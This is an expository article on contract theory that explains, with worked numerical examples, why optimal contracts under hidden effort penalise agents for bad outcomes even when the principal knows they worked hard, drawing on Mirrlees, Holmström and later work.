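# Why optimal incentive contracts punish agents the principal knows worked hard

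## The hidden-effort problem and what the principal knows

An agency relationship exists whenever one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal. Ross, in *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), found elements of agency in essentially every contractual arrangement, from employment to the relation between the state and the governed. The theory of incentive contracts is about what the principal should promise the agent when she cannot see what he does. An employer cannot watch a worker all day, and an insurer cannot check whether a policyholder locks his doors. Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard, a term from the insurance trade. In their models, the agent's "effort" means anything he does that helps the principal but is a burden to him.

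In the standard model, the principal's best contract makes hard work the agent's best choice, so she can be sure that he works hard. The same contract cuts his pay when results are bad, even though she is still sure he worked hard. A small numerical example shows how both can be true.

### One project, two outcomes

A principal wants an agent to carry out a project that will either succeed or fail. The project succeeds 80% of the time if the agent works hard and 40% of the time if he shirks. His utility (a measure of how well off he is) equals the square root of his pay, minus 1 if he works hard. He could get a utility of 4 elsewhere. The principal is risk neutral, meaning she cares only about how much money she makes on average.

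The square root makes the agent risk averse. A coin toss between 16 and 36 pays 26 on average but gives him a utility of 5, the same as a certain 25, so he would give up one unit of average pay to avoid the gamble. Making only the agent risk averse is a modelling choice. Goldstein defends it in *Moral Hazard*, a set of Wharton School lecture slides, on the grounds that an owner can spread her money over many ventures, while a manager usually has one job.

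The textbook *The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001) sets out the order of events. The principal offers a contract, the agent accepts or refuses it, the agent chooses his effort, the outcome occurs, and the two carry out the contract. The contract specifies, before the agent acts, what he will receive after each possible outcome.

Suppose first that effort can be a term of the contract because the principal and a court can both observe it, and the court will punish an agent who promised to work and did not. The principal then only has to make the job worth taking. This requirement is the participation constraint: the agent must expect at least as much from the contract as from his best alternative. A flat wage of 25 meets it exactly, since √25 − 1 = 4. This is the cheapest contract that does, because if his pay varied, it would have to be higher on average to compensate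 him for the risk. *Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen 2005) defines such a first-best contract as the one the parties would reach if they had the same information and could write every variable into the contract.

When the principal can't observe effort, an agent paid a flat 25 gets a utility of 4 if he works hard and 5 if he shirks, so he shirks. The principal is then paying 25 for something she could have had for 16, since an agent who plans to shirk accepts 16 (√16 = 4). No flat wage gets him to work hard, because he collects it whatever he does. To get hard work, she has to satisfy a second requirement, the incentive constraint, which says that the agent must do at least as well by working hard as by shirking.

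Write s for the square root of his pay after success and f for the square root of his pay after failure. The two constraints are then

participation: 0.8s + 0.2f − 1 ≥ 4

incentive: 0.8s + 0.2f − 1 ≥ 0.4s + 0.6f

Hard work raises the agent's chance of success by 0.4 and lowers his utility by 1, so the incentive constraint reduces to 0.4(s − f) ≥ 1, or s − f ≥ 2.5. Success has to be worth at least 2.5 more to him than failure.

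At the cheapest contract both constraints hold with equality. If the agent expected more than 4, the principal could lower s and f by the same small amount, saving money without changing his incentive. If the gap were wider than 2.5, she could narrow it while keeping his average utility the same, and he would bear less risk and accept lower average pay. Setting s = f + 2.5 in the participation constraint gives f + 2 = 5, so f = 3 and s = 5.5. Squaring these utilities converts them to money, so she pays 30.25 after success and 9 after failure. Laffont and Martimort's general formula for two outcomes and two effort levels gives the same figures once the outside option, which they set at zero, is changed to 4.

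Her average payment is 0.8 × 30.25 + 0.2 × 9 = 26, one unit more than in the first-best. This contract is the second-best, the best she can do when effort is hidden.

| Contract | Pay after success | Pay after failure | Agent's expected utility if he works | Agent's expected utility if he shirks | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low flat wage | 16 | 16 | 3 | 4 (he shirks) | 16 |
| Flat wage, effort hidden | 25 | 25 | 4 | 5 (he shirks) | 25 |
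| Flat wage, effort in the contract | 25 | 25 | 4 (he works) | ruled out | 25 |
| Best contract, effort hidden | 30.25 | 9 | 4 (he works) | 4 | 26 |

The extra unit leaves the agent no better off, since his expected utility is 4 either way. It compensates him for bearing risk, and in this example it equals the variance of his utility from pay, 0.8 × 0.2 × 2.5² = 1. This cost rises quickly as the outcome becomes a poorer guide to effort. If a shirker succeeded 60% of the time instead of 40%, the gap s − f would have to be 5, the principal would pay 36 after success and 1 after failure, and the average payment would rise to 29.

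In the last row of the table, the agent does equally well by working, by shirking and by going elsewhere. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, adopt the usual convention that an indifferent agent takes the action the principal prefers, though slightly higher pay after success would also break the tie. Hard work costs the principal 10 more than shirking (26 against 16) and raises the chance of success by 0.4, so it is worth buying only if success is worth at least 25 more to her than failure. If she could contract on effort, the threshold would be 22.5. When the difference lies between 22.5 and 25, she therefore settles for shirking, although she would pay for hard work if she could contract on it. In what follows, the difference is comfortably above 25.

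### Nothing left to infer

The model assumes that the principal knows the agent's utility function and the two success rates, and she used them to design this contract. She can therefore work out that he will work hard. One project in five still fails, so about twenty of every hundred agents who take the contract will receive 9, even though she knows they all worked hard.

Bengt Holmström has twice remarked on how odd it is that the best contract treats the outcome as evidence about effort the principal already knows. In *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979), he showed that this contract ties pay to how much more likely the outcome is under hard work than under shirking, as though the principal were weighing evidence. He conceded in a footnote that this reading is "not quite accurate", because the principal already knows what a rational agent will do, though he thought it corresponded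 well with reasoning in practice. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), he called the resemblance to statistical inference quite surprising, since there is "nothing to infer" by the time the outcome arrives.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. Let p be the probability that the principal gives to shirking before she sees the outcome. A shirker fails 60% of the time and a hard worker 20%, so after a failure her belief becomes

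P(shirked, given failure) = 0.6p / [0.6p + 0.2(1 − p)]

Under the best contract p is zero, so the numerator is zero, and so is the probability that the agent shirked, even after a failure. If the principal had instead started by thinking that one agent in ten shirks, a failure would raise her estimate to 25%, and she could reasonably treat it as grounds for suspicion. Suppose she could see ten independent trials of the same choice of effort, all of them failures. Each failure triples the odds of shirking, so a principal who started at one in a thousand would end up about 98% sure that he shirked. One who started at zero would stay at zero and attribute all ten failures to bad luck, as long as a hard worker can fail at all.

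Some of the puzzle's sharpness comes from the model's strict assumptions. An actual employer does not know her worker's cost of effort exactly. If one worker in ten found hard work twice as costly as the rest, he would shirk under the 30.25 and 9 contract, because the gain from working is worth only 1 to him. The employer's p would then be a tenth, and a failure would be evidence that the agent had shirked. The strict assumptions are still useful because they remove all doubt about whether the agent worked, and the penalty remains. Doubt about this agent therefore cannot be the reason for the penalty.

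### Prediction, observation and the court

The principal's knowledge that the agent works hard is a prediction that depends on the contract. Suppose she reasoned that the agent is bound to work hard, so a failure must be bad luck, and she may as well pay 25 instead of 9 after a failure while still paying 30.25 for success. If he anticipated this, working would raise his expected utility from pay by only 0.4 × (5.5 − 5) = 0.2, which is less than his disutility of effort, 1. He would shirk, and her belief that he worked hard would be false. She can be certain of his effort only if he expects to be paid 9 after a failure.

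Observing the agent's effort would be different, because what the principal saw would stay true whatever she then paid him. Rasmusen writes that when several levels of effort can produce the same output, the principal cannot deduce effort from output "without assuming equilibrium behavior on the part of the agent". Ross addressed an early form of the objection in 1973. He noted that if the principal knows exactly how the agent will respond to every fee, it might seem that she could simply tell him what to do, but she cannot monitor whether he does it.

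Even if the principal saw the agent's effort herself, that would not be enough, because a contract can depend only on what a court can check. Rasmusen gives the example of a client who promises a barber $50 for an especially good haircut and $10 for any other, a term no court could enforce. An employer may also be able to tell that a worker is slacking without being able to prove it. Suppose the principal stands behind the agent all day and promises him 25 if she sees him work and much less if she does not. Once the work is over, she saves money by denying what she saw, and a judge has only her word against his. So while the parties carry out the contract as signed, she can replace the penalty only with an observation she could put before a court. With such a record, she would pay every hard worker a flat 25, including the unlucky fifth, and the record would be worth up to one unit per project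 to her.

The principal must also be able to apply the contract after the agent has worked, even if she would then prefer to change it. Economists call this ability commitment. The standard model assumes she has it, with courts that punish whoever breaks the agreement. After a success she owes the agent 30.25 even though his work is already finished, and after a failure he gets 9 even if she feels sorry for him. Without commitment, an agent who expected her to relent would have little reason to work.

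Much of this was known by the early 1970s. Spence and Zeckhauser's *Insurance, Information, and Individual Action* (1971) showed that an insurer who can monitor the policyholder's precautions avoids the incentive problem, while an insurer who sees only the losses has to provide less protection. Ross (1973) extended the question to agency in general and identified when the need to motivate the agent does not reduce efficiency.

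The problem disappears if the agent is risk neutral. Suppose his utility is his pay, minus 1 if he works hard, and his outside option is still 4. The principal still needs the gap of 2.5, so she can pay him 5.5 after success and 3 after failure. His average pay is 5, the same as if effort were in the contract. He still earns less when the project fails, but he doesn't mind the risk, so she doesn't have to pay him extra to bear it. Holmström describes an equivalent scheme in which the principal rents the enterprise to the agent for a fixed sum and lets him keep what it earns. Laffont and Martimort add that the agent must be able to bear the loss; if his pay cannot fall far enough, hidden effort becomes expensive again.

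The problem also disappears if there is no noise. If hard work always succeeded and shirking always failed, the principal could offer 25 for success and 16 or less for failure, and no hard worker would ever receive the lower amount. Harris and Raviv proved that the principal gains nothing by monitoring the agent in either case. Noise and risk aversion together normally make hidden effort costly, though Holmström points to one exception, where luck plays a part but some results are impossible for an agent who has worked hard.

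## Mirrlees's examples: penalties for outcomes that hard work rules out or makes rare (1974 to 1975)

Economists call Holmström's exception moving support, because the support (the set of outcomes that can occur) shifts with effort. An agent who produces a result that hard work rules out must have shirked. James Mirrlees, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on incentives, studied a more difficult case, in which a hard worker can produce any result, however bad. He showed that the principal can still come as close as she likes to the first-best by threatening an enormous penalty for results that hard work makes very rare.

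### When a bad result proves shirking

Suppose output equals the agent's effort e plus luck, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Output then lies between e and e + 1. An agent who chooses an effort of 1 produces between 1 and 2, so an agent who produces 0.8 must have chosen less than 1.

As in the previous section, the agent's utility is the square root of his pay minus his cost of effort, and he can get a utility of 4 elsewhere. Effort e costs him e², so each extra bit costs more than the last. If a unit of output is worth 20 to the principal, she would write an effort of e* = 1 into a contract. This costs the agent 1, so the first-best wage is again 25.

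She can get this effort without observing it. She pays 25 if output is at least 1, and otherwise pays less, so that his utility falls by a penalty P. An agent who chooses an effort e below 1 produces too little with probability 1 − e, so his expected loss is P(1 − e). He saves 1 − e², which equals (1 − e)(1 + e) and is less than 2(1 − e), so a penalty of 2 deters every effort below 1. An agent who chooses 0.9 saves 0.19 and loses 0.2 on average, and one who chooses 0.5 saves 0.75 and loses 1. With this penalty, his utility from pay is 3 if output falls short, which means she pays him 9. If the penalty were only 1.8, his best choice would be 0.9.

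The figure of 2 is the agent's marginal cost of effort at e*. When costs are convex, marginal cost is lower at every smaller effort, so cutting effort by d saves at most d times the marginal cost at e*. The same cut raises the chance of a penalty by d. This argument covers only cuts of up to one unit, because a one-unit cut already makes the penalty certain. If the required effort were 3, the marginal cost would be 6, but an agent who did nothing would save 9, so the penalty would have to be at least 9.

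An agent who works hard under this contract always receives 25 and bears no risk, so the principal reaches the first-best. The threatened payment of 9 is the same as for a failure in the two-outcome example, where one hard worker in five received it. Holmström says such a scheme works because an agent can be certain of avoiding the penalty by working hard, and because a result below the line proves that he did not work hard.

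In a footnote to his 1979 paper, Holmstrom uses the uniform distribution to illustrate ideas that he credits to Frøystein Gjesdal's 1976 work. In another, he notes that Mirrlees had made a similar argument in 1974. He also points out that Spence and Zeckhauser, and Harris and Raviv, gave incorrect solutions to problems of this kind. Their methods assumed that pay varies smoothly with output, but in this example the contract that works has a sudden drop in pay at e*.

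### When nothing is proof

Now suppose luck follows a normal distribution, the bell curve. Output has a mean of 1 if the agent works hard and 0 if he shirks, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and working hard lowers his utility by 1 unit. Any output is possible either way, so no result proves that he shirked.

Some results are still strong evidence. The likelihood ratio l(x) is the probability of outcome x under high effort divided by its probability under low effort (for a continuous outcome such as this one, the ratio of the two densities). Dividing one bell curve by the other gives

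l(x) = exp(x − ½)

At an output of ½ the ratio is 1, so the result is no evidence either way. At −1 the ratio is 0.22, at −3 it is 0.03, and at −10 it is about 0.00003. It falls towards zero as output gets worse but never reaches it, so a very bad result is nearly as good as proof of shirking, and the principal can use it in nearly the same way.

The principal picks a cut-off, pays a flat wage for any output above it and imposes a penalty P below it. Suppose a hard worker falls below the cut-off with probability q and a shirker with the larger probability r. Working hard then saves the agent (r − q)P on average, which must be at least 1, so the smallest penalty that works is 1/(r − q). With that penalty, a hard worker's expected loss is q/(r − q), or 1/(r/q − 1). This loss depends only on the ratio r/q, which grows without limit as the cut-off moves down, so the loss shrinks towards zero.

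| Cut-off | Hard workers who fall below it | Shirkers who fall below it | Penalty needed (units of utility) | Hard worker's expected loss (units of utility) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.4 | 0.167 |
| −2 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47 | 0.063 |
| −3 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 759 | 0.024 |

With each step down, fewer agents fall below the line, but those who do face a harsher penalty. Gary Becker's 1968 proposal to combine large fines with rare detection also trades frequency for severity. The principal has to raise the flat wage to make up for the agent's expected loss from the penalty, so as that loss shrinks towards zero, her cost approaches the first-best.

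As in the two-outcome example, everyone the principal punishes has worked hard. Out of 100,000 hard workers, about 2,300 fall below a cut-off of −1, about 135 below −2 and about 3 below −3, all through bad luck. The principal has to carry out the threat occasionally, unlike in the uniform example, where it cost nothing because she never had to.

To see how severe these penalties are, suppose the first-best wage is $50,000 and the agent's utility is the logarithm of his pay, so his utility falls without limit as pay approaches zero. With the cut-off at −1, the principal pays about $59,100 normally and about $38 to an agent who falls below the cut-off. With the cut-off at −2, she pays about $53,300 normally and less than a trillionth of a cent to an agent who falls below it. Her average payment is about $57,800 with the cut-off at −1, $53,200 at −2 and $51,200 at −3.

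### Why there is no best contract

Lowering the cut-off and raising the penalty always reduces the principal's cost, but the expected loss stays positive, so every contract of this kind costs more than the first-best. She can't use the limit of these contracts, because it is a flat wage with no penalty, and an agent on a flat wage shirks. No contract is optimal, because she can improve on any contract she writes.

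In *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, written in 1975, Mirrlees (1999) set out general conditions under which contracts tied to outcomes can approximate the first-best arbitrarily closely. This was a problem for a theory meant to describe the best contract, and Holmstrom concluded that an optimum may commonly fail to exist when pay has no bounds. He therefore bounded pay, because in practice the agent's wealth limits what he can lose and the principal's wealth limits what she can pay. He also proved that the principal cannot fully reach the first-best if the probability of each outcome changes smoothly with effort. This result does not apply to the uniform example, where the probability jumps from zero at the edge of the range of outcomes.

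### What the scheme requires

The scheme works only if the likelihood ratio falls to zero, and for many distributions it doesn't. For example, suppose a repairman's diligence doubles the average time before a machine breaks down, from one year to two, and the time follows an exponential distribution. The worst possible result is an immediate breakdown, and shirking makes that only twice as likely. A hard worker's expected loss is therefore at least as large as his cost of effort wherever the principal sets the cut-off, so she can't get near the first-best by making it more lenient. The scheme also fails with fat-tailed distributions, in which disasters are common enough under hard work to be weak evidence of shirking.

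In *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments*, Kadan and Swinkels (2004) rule out Mirrlees's example by assuming that a small cut in effort can raise the probability of any outcome by only a limited proportion, so no outcome comes close to proving that the agent cut effort.

The principal also has to know the exact distribution far out in the tail, where she has almost no data. Suppose that one time in a thousand a fire destroys the agent's output, whether or not he worked. This hardly changes his incentive to work, but at a cut-off of −3 it raises a hard worker's chance of a penalty from about 3 in 100,000 to about 103 in 100,000, and his expected loss from 0.024 to 0.78. At −2 the expected loss rises only from 0.063 to 0.11, so −2 is now the best of the three cut-offs. A principal who overlooked the fire and chose −3 would be offering a job that a well-informed agent would refuse.

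The scheme may also fail if the agent can control more than the mean of output, which is all he controls in the table. Suppose he could also halve the spread without extra effort, for instance by abandoning risky work before the losses mount. If he shirked and halved the spread, his output would fall below −1 exactly as often as a hard worker's with the usual spread, and below −2 or −3 far less often. Working hard as well would then lower his expected loss by at most 0.17, which is less than the disutility of 1 from the effort, so he would avoid disasters without working hard.

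The result is also weaker, but still holds, when the agent has finer choices of effort. If he can choose any mean between 0 and 1, and choosing a mean of m lowers his utility by m, the penalties in the table are too small to stop him from cutting his effort slightly. The principal needs penalties of about 18.5, 226 and 7,472 at the three cut-offs, and the hard worker's expected losses become 0.42, 0.30 and 0.24. These losses still fall towards zero, but much more slowly.

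### A floor under the agent's pay

The most obvious objection to Mirrlees's scheme is that no employer can take 759 units of utility from anyone. With the square-root utility of the earlier example, pay cannot fall below zero, and losing the whole wage lowers the agent's utility by only a little more than 5, which is less than the penalty in the first row of the table. The principal therefore can't move the cut-off much below −0.7, and at that point the unlucky agent receives almost nothing.

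Economists call a floor of this kind limited liability. It stops the sequence, so a best contract exists again, but it can also make hard work much more expensive for the principal. In the earlier example, the project succeeds 80% of the time with hard work and 40% without, and the principal pays 30.25 after success and 9 after failure. If the law forbids her to pay less than 16, the agent gets a utility of 4 from his pay after failure, so he must get 6.5 after success to keep the gap of 2.5. That requires a payment of 42.25 and raises her average payment from 26 to 37. The agent's expected utility, net of effort, is 5, compared with 4 elsewhere, so the floor benefits him, though he still earns less when he fails through bad luck.

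Kadan and Swinkels derive the best contract for a given level of effort when the agent's pay cannot fall below a minimum. The principal pays the minimum over a range of low outcomes and rewards performance only above that range, as with a salesman who earns a base salary plus commission once his sales pass a threshold. If the minimum is high enough for the agent to earn more than he could elsewhere, the principal should pay only the minimum for any result below the point where extra effort most reduces the chance of falling short. From this they argue that a firm adding incentives to a manager's existing salary should reward him only if the share price rises above a level not far below today's, which is closer to giving him options than shares.

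A floor on pay can affect a contract even if nobody is ever paid the minimum. Kadan and Swinkels describe a salesman who, without a floor, would have to pay the firm $10,000 in bad periods. If the law forbids negative pay, the firm may aim for a different level of effort, and the best contract may then never pay him less than $20,000. Someone who saw only his payslips would wrongly conclude that the floor had no effect.

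Limited liability also makes the theory easier to use. Azevedo and Wolff (2025) show in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* that a unique best contract exists under limited liability when the agent's outside option is good enough.

### Lenient cut-offs with a great deal of data

Mirrlees's principal sees one number and makes up for its imprecision with an enormous penalty. A principal who sees a lot of data can keep the lenient cut-off without that penalty. In *Monitoring with Rich Data*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) study a principal who observes many independent signals of a single choice of effort, such as reviews from every student on a course. They set a minimum level of pay and ask how quickly the principal's cost falls to the first-best as the number of signals n grows.

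The gap shrinks exponentially with the number of signals n, and a contract with only two wages shrinks it at the same rate as the best contract of any form. The rate is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution of signals under the target effort and the distribution under the less demanding effort level that is hardest to tell from it. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. For normal signals with mean 1 or 0 and standard deviation 1, it is ½, so the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to exp(−n/2).

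To achieve this rate, the principal must set the pass mark as low as she can while still giving the agent a reason to work. Suppose she averages 20 such signals. With a pass mark of 0.5, halfway between the two means, about 1.3% of hard workers fail and 1.3% of shirkers pass. With a pass mark of 0.1, about a third of shirkers pass, but only 3 in 100,000 hard workers fail. Hard workers fail about as often with Mirrlees's cut-off of −3, but his penalty was 759 units of utility, while the penalty needed here is about 1.5.

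No one shirks under this contract, so a shirker's one-in-three chance of passing matters only because it makes shirking more tempting, and the principal can offset that with a slightly bigger penalty. But a hard worker does bear the risk of failing, and she has to pay him for it. For the same reason, precise bad news is worth more to her than precise good news. Frick and colleagues compare a monitor that gives a bad signal for 80% of shirkers and 1% of hard workers with one that gives it for 99% of shirkers and 20% of hard workers. With enough data the first is better, whatever the agent's preferences, because it rarely gives a bad signal for a hard worker.

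Contracts that vary pay continuously with the data do much worse than two-wage contracts. In an example with normal signals where the first-best wage is about 16.1, their formulas imply that after 20 signals the best linear contract costs about 0.65 more than the first-best, and the best two-wage contract at most 0.004 more. Under linear pay, a hard worker's wage changes with every small fluctuation in the data, while under a low pass mark it stays the same for nearly all the results he is likely to produce. Frick and colleagues suggest that practice may fit the theory, citing a survey in which firms with bonus schemes most often reported paying the bonus to at least three-quarters of their workers. This is weak support, since firms could have many other reasons to be generous.

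The case for a lenient pass mark depends on how low pay can go. If the minimum pay is so high that an agent would rather take the job and shirk than go elsewhere, any increase in a shirker's chance of passing raises what the principal must pay hard workers. The best pass mark then treats failing a hard worker and passing a shirker symmetrically, and the gap to the first-best closes more slowly. With the normal signals above, the rate falls from ½ to ⅛, so she needs about four times as much data to come equally close.

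The result also requires the agent's possible effort levels to be distinct enough to tell apart in the data. If he can reduce his effort by arbitrarily small amounts, the gap no longer shrinks exponentially, even under the best contract. The same problem arises if he can adjust his effort as often as signals arrive, because a single lapse then affects too little of the data for a test to detect.

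## Holmström's formula: pay follows the likelihood ratio (1979)

When something rules out Mirrlees's ruinous penalties, the best contract can pay a different amount after every outcome. In 1974 Mirrlees derived the single condition that determines all of these amounts, and Holmström gave it the interpretation that economists still use. Under this condition, the agent's pay after an outcome depends on the likelihood ratio l(x), which is how many times likelier that outcome is under hard work than under shirking.

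### Deriving the condition

Suppose again that the agent either works hard or shirks, and that the principal wants hard work. Let s(x) be the money she pays him after outcome x (in the two-outcome example, s was the square root of the payment). His utility from money is u, hard work lowers his utility by c, and he can get utility U elsewhere. Outcome x has probability f_H(x) if he works hard and f_L(x) if he shirks.

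The principal chooses the payments that make her average payment, Σ f_H(x) s(x), as small as possible, subject to the two constraints:

participation: Σ f_H(x) u(s(x)) − c ≥ U

incentive: Σ [f_H(x) − f_L(x)] u(s(x)) ≥ c

The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint. The multiplier λ is the amount by which her average payment rises if she has to give the agent one more unit of expected utility. The multiplier μ is the amount by which it rises if working has to beat shirking by one more unit. Both are rates, so they are exact only for small changes. She then minimises a single expression, the Lagrangian:

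Σ f_H s − λ[Σ f_H u − c − U] − μ[Σ (f_H − f_L) u − c]

At the best contract, a tiny change in any one payment leaves this expression unchanged. Raising s(x) by a dollar adds f_H(x) dollars to the average payment, and it raises the agent's utility after x by u′(s(x)), his marginal utility of money. The gain and the cost therefore balance when

f_H(x) = λ f_H(x) u′(s(x)) + μ [f_H(x) − f_L(x)] u′(s(x))

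Dividing both sides by f_H(x) u′(s(x)) gives the formula:

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ [1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)] = λ + μ [1 − 1/l(x)]

The left-hand side is the principal's cost, in dollars, of giving the agent one more unit of utility at his current pay. A risk-averse agent gains less utility from each extra dollar as his pay rises, so this cost rises with pay. A larger right-hand side therefore means higher pay, and l(x) is the only part of it that changes with the outcome.

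In the two-outcome example, utility is the square root of pay, so 1/u′ is twice the square root of pay. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2 for success and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for failure. The formula reproduces the two payments with λ = 10 and μ = 2.

| Outcome | l(x) | 1 − 1/l(x) | 10 + 2[1 − 1/l(x)] | Square root of pay | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2 | 0.5 | 11 | 5.5 | 30.25 |
| Failure | 1/3 | −2 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

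This calculation checks the two multipliers. If the agent's expected utility from pay had to be K and the advantage of working had to be G, the cheapest contract would cost K² + G² on average, which is 26 at the actual values of K = 5 and G = 1. A small increase in K costs 2K = 10 per unit, and a small increase in G costs 2G = 2 per unit. If the agent's disutility from hard work were 1.1 instead of 1, K and G would each rise by 0.1, and the average payment would rise by 1.22, close to the 1.2 calculated from the multipliers.

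Both multipliers have to be positive. If μ were zero, pay would be the same after every outcome and the agent would shirk. If λ were zero, the participation constraint would cost the principal nothing, but Holmström points out that without it she could save money by lowering the agent's utility equally after every outcome.

A floor on pay can stop her from doing that. With the minimum payment of 16, the agent expects more than he could get elsewhere, so λ is 0, and μ rises to 26. After success the right-hand side is 13, which gives the payment of 42.25. After failure it is −52, and no payment satisfies the formula, because 1/u′ is always positive, so she pays the minimum instead. In Holmström's general version of this rule, the agent receives the floor or the ceiling wherever the formula calls for a payment outside the permitted range.

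Mirrlees's problem of the missing optimum also shows up in the formula. With normally distributed luck and no floor on pay, 1/l(x) grows without limit as output gets worse. For any positive λ and μ, the right-hand side therefore turns negative somewhere in the lower tail, where no payment can satisfy the formula. Holmström explains that Mirrlees's sequence of ever harsher contracts avoids this only because μ shrinks towards zero.

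### Where a penalty is worth its cost

The algebra has a simple economic reason behind it. Suppose the principal takes one unit of utility from the agent after outcome x. A hard worker loses it with probability f_H(x) and a shirker with probability f_L(x), so the advantage of working grows by f_L(x) − f_H(x). The only person she ever has to compensate for the risk is a hard worker, because nobody shirks under this contract, and he bears it with probability f_H(x). The incentive she gets for each unit of risk is therefore

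[f_L(x) − f_H(x)] / f_H(x) = 1/l(x) − 1

For failure, the ratio is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.2 = 2. A bonus for success also adds 0.4 to the advantage of working for each unit of utility, but a hard worker collects it 80% of the time, so the ratio is 0.5. A flat wage of 25 would give the agent a utility of 5. The best contract gives him a utility of 3 after failure, 2 less than the flat wage, and 5.5 after success, 0.5 more. The sizes of these changes are proportional to the two ratios. Holmström calls the general version a benefit-cost ratio for departing from full insurance.

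The principal spreads penalties over several outcomes instead of putting the whole penalty on the one with the best likelihood ratio, because the cost of risk rises faster than the penalty. With square-root utility, setting the agent's utility t units from its average at outcome x adds f_H(x)t² to her average pay. Doubling a penalty therefore doubles the incentive but quadruples the cost.

For example, suppose failure can be partial or total. A hard worker has a partial failure 15% of the time and a total failure 5% of the time, while a shirker has each 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1/2 for a partial failure and 1/6 for a total one. Each of the following contracts gets the agent to work hard and gives him the same expected utility as before.

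| Contract | Success | Partial failure | Total failure | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pay after either failure | 30.25 | 9 | 9 | 26 |
| Penalty only after total failure | 27.04 | 27.04 | 1.44 | 25.76 |
| Holmström's formula | 28.22 | 19.14 | 3.52 | 25.63 |

Punishing only total failure costs the principal less than punishing both failures equally, since total failure is much rarer among hard workers. Holmström's formula costs her even less because it adds a mild penalty for partial failure, which lets her reduce the severe penalty for total failure.

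The agent's pay in the formula doesn't depend on how much an outcome costs the principal. If one kind of failure lost her a hundred times as much as another but had the same likelihood ratio, the agent would receive the same pay after both. The size of her losses matters only for whether hard work is worth paying for. Hart and Holmstrom, in *The theory of contracts*, use this to show how little the model restricts the shape of pay. They take a problem with an increasing pay schedule and relabel each outcome so that output is a linear function of the pay it earns. The relabeling doesn't change the information about effort, so the same payments are still best, and the best contract is now linear in output.

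### What the principal believes

The formula contains f_L(x), the probability of x if the agent shirks, but not p, the probability that he did shirk. The principal needs f_L(x) to work out how well he would do by shirking. She has to make shirking unattractive even though nobody does it under this contract, because somebody would if she didn't. So an employer who has watched a hundred agents work hard under the contract has no reason to soften it for the next one.

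Hart and Holmstrom nevertheless show that the formula can be written in terms of beliefs. Pick any probability of shirking p between 0 and 1 as a notional starting point, and let p(x) be what Bayes' rule makes of it after outcome x. The formula then becomes

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ [p − p(x)] / [p(1 − p(x))]

The agent loses pay after outcomes that make shirking look more probable and gains pay after outcomes that make it look less probable. The initial probability of shirking, p, does not affect the size of the fraction. With p = 0.1, a failure raises the probability of shirking to 0.25, and the fraction is −0.15/0.075 = −2. With p = 0.5, a failure raises it to 0.75, and the fraction is −0.25/0.125, again −2. The exception is the belief the principal holds in the model, where she is certain that the agent worked, so p = 0 and the fraction becomes 0/0. Her pay schedule therefore matches that of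 someone who has doubts, however small.

Holmström has grown more cautious in comparing the optimal contract to statistical inference. In 1979, he treated the term multiplying μ as a measure of how strongly an outcome suggests that the agent fell short of the required effort, and wrote that bonuses and penalties should be proportional to it. In a footnote, he defended this reading on the grounds that it matches reasoning in practice. That defence depends on what real employers think, and many of them do have doubts about their employees' effort. In his 2016 lecture, he wrote that the contract is designed "as if the principal were making inferences about the agent's choice". This describes only the form of the contract, and in the model it is exactly true. Hart and Holmström likewise write that agency is "not an inference problem in a strict statistical sense".

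The resemblance to an investigation also holds when the agent has several ways to shirk. If he is indifferent between hard work and, say, both idling and cutting corners, each way of shirking has its own incentive constraint and its own multiplier. Holmström explains, crediting Paul Milgrom, that the principal then compares the outcome under hard work with the outcome under a random mixture of the ways to shirk, weighted by the multipliers. These weights play the role of prior probabilities in a real investigation, but they depend on her marginal cost of deterring each kind of shirking, not on how probable it is.

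### Tests and verdicts

A statistician deciding whether an agent worked hard would also use the likelihood ratio. Neyman and Pearson showed that, among all tests that wrongly fail the same share of hard workers, the one that catches the most shirkers fails everyone whose outcome has a likelihood ratio below some cut-off. Such a test can only pass or fail the agent, while Holmström's formula gives a different payment for each likelihood ratio. In some versions of the problem, though, the best contract is a pass-or-fail test.

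Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Delegated Classification*, study a client who hires a provider to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The client can't see how much training data the provider paid for, so she bases his pay on the classifier's accuracy on cases she has held back. The provider is risk neutral and his pay cannot fall below zero. The client wants to minimize the largest payment she might have to make, rather than the average payment.

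When the provider chooses between a small and a large dataset, the best contract pays the whole budget for any result that is at least as likely with the large dataset, and nothing otherwise. The budget is the extra cost of the large dataset divided by the total variation distance between the two distributions of results, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. In the example with two kinds of failure, this distance is 0.4. A risk-neutral agent whose effort costs 1 would get 2.5 for success and nothing for either failure, although a total failure is much stronger evidence of shirking than a partial one. Saig and colleagues prove that the contract is equivalent to the test with the smallest sum of error rates. In the example, that test passes 40% of shirkers and fails 20% of hard workers, a sum of 0.6.

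The difference comes from what the client is trying to minimize. If she cares only about the largest payment, it doesn't matter to her how often a hard worker goes unpaid, so she has no reason to divide by f_H(x). She pays the full amount for every outcome that is more likely under high effort and nothing for the rest. The agent is risk-neutral, so he doesn't mind the sudden drop.

If the principal may use only two payments, the contract for a risk-averse agent is a test. Jeong, Su and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* for an agent who runs a noisy system, such as the frequency control of a power grid, and can choose a cheap or a costly way of controlling it. The principal pays the higher amount if the likelihood ratio of the system's recorded behaviour is above a cut-off, which she chooses together with the payments and which need not be 1. In the table above,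 the better of the two two-payment contracts withholds pay only after total failure. An agent with a partial failure gets the full wage, although a shirker is twice as likely as a hard worker to produce that result.

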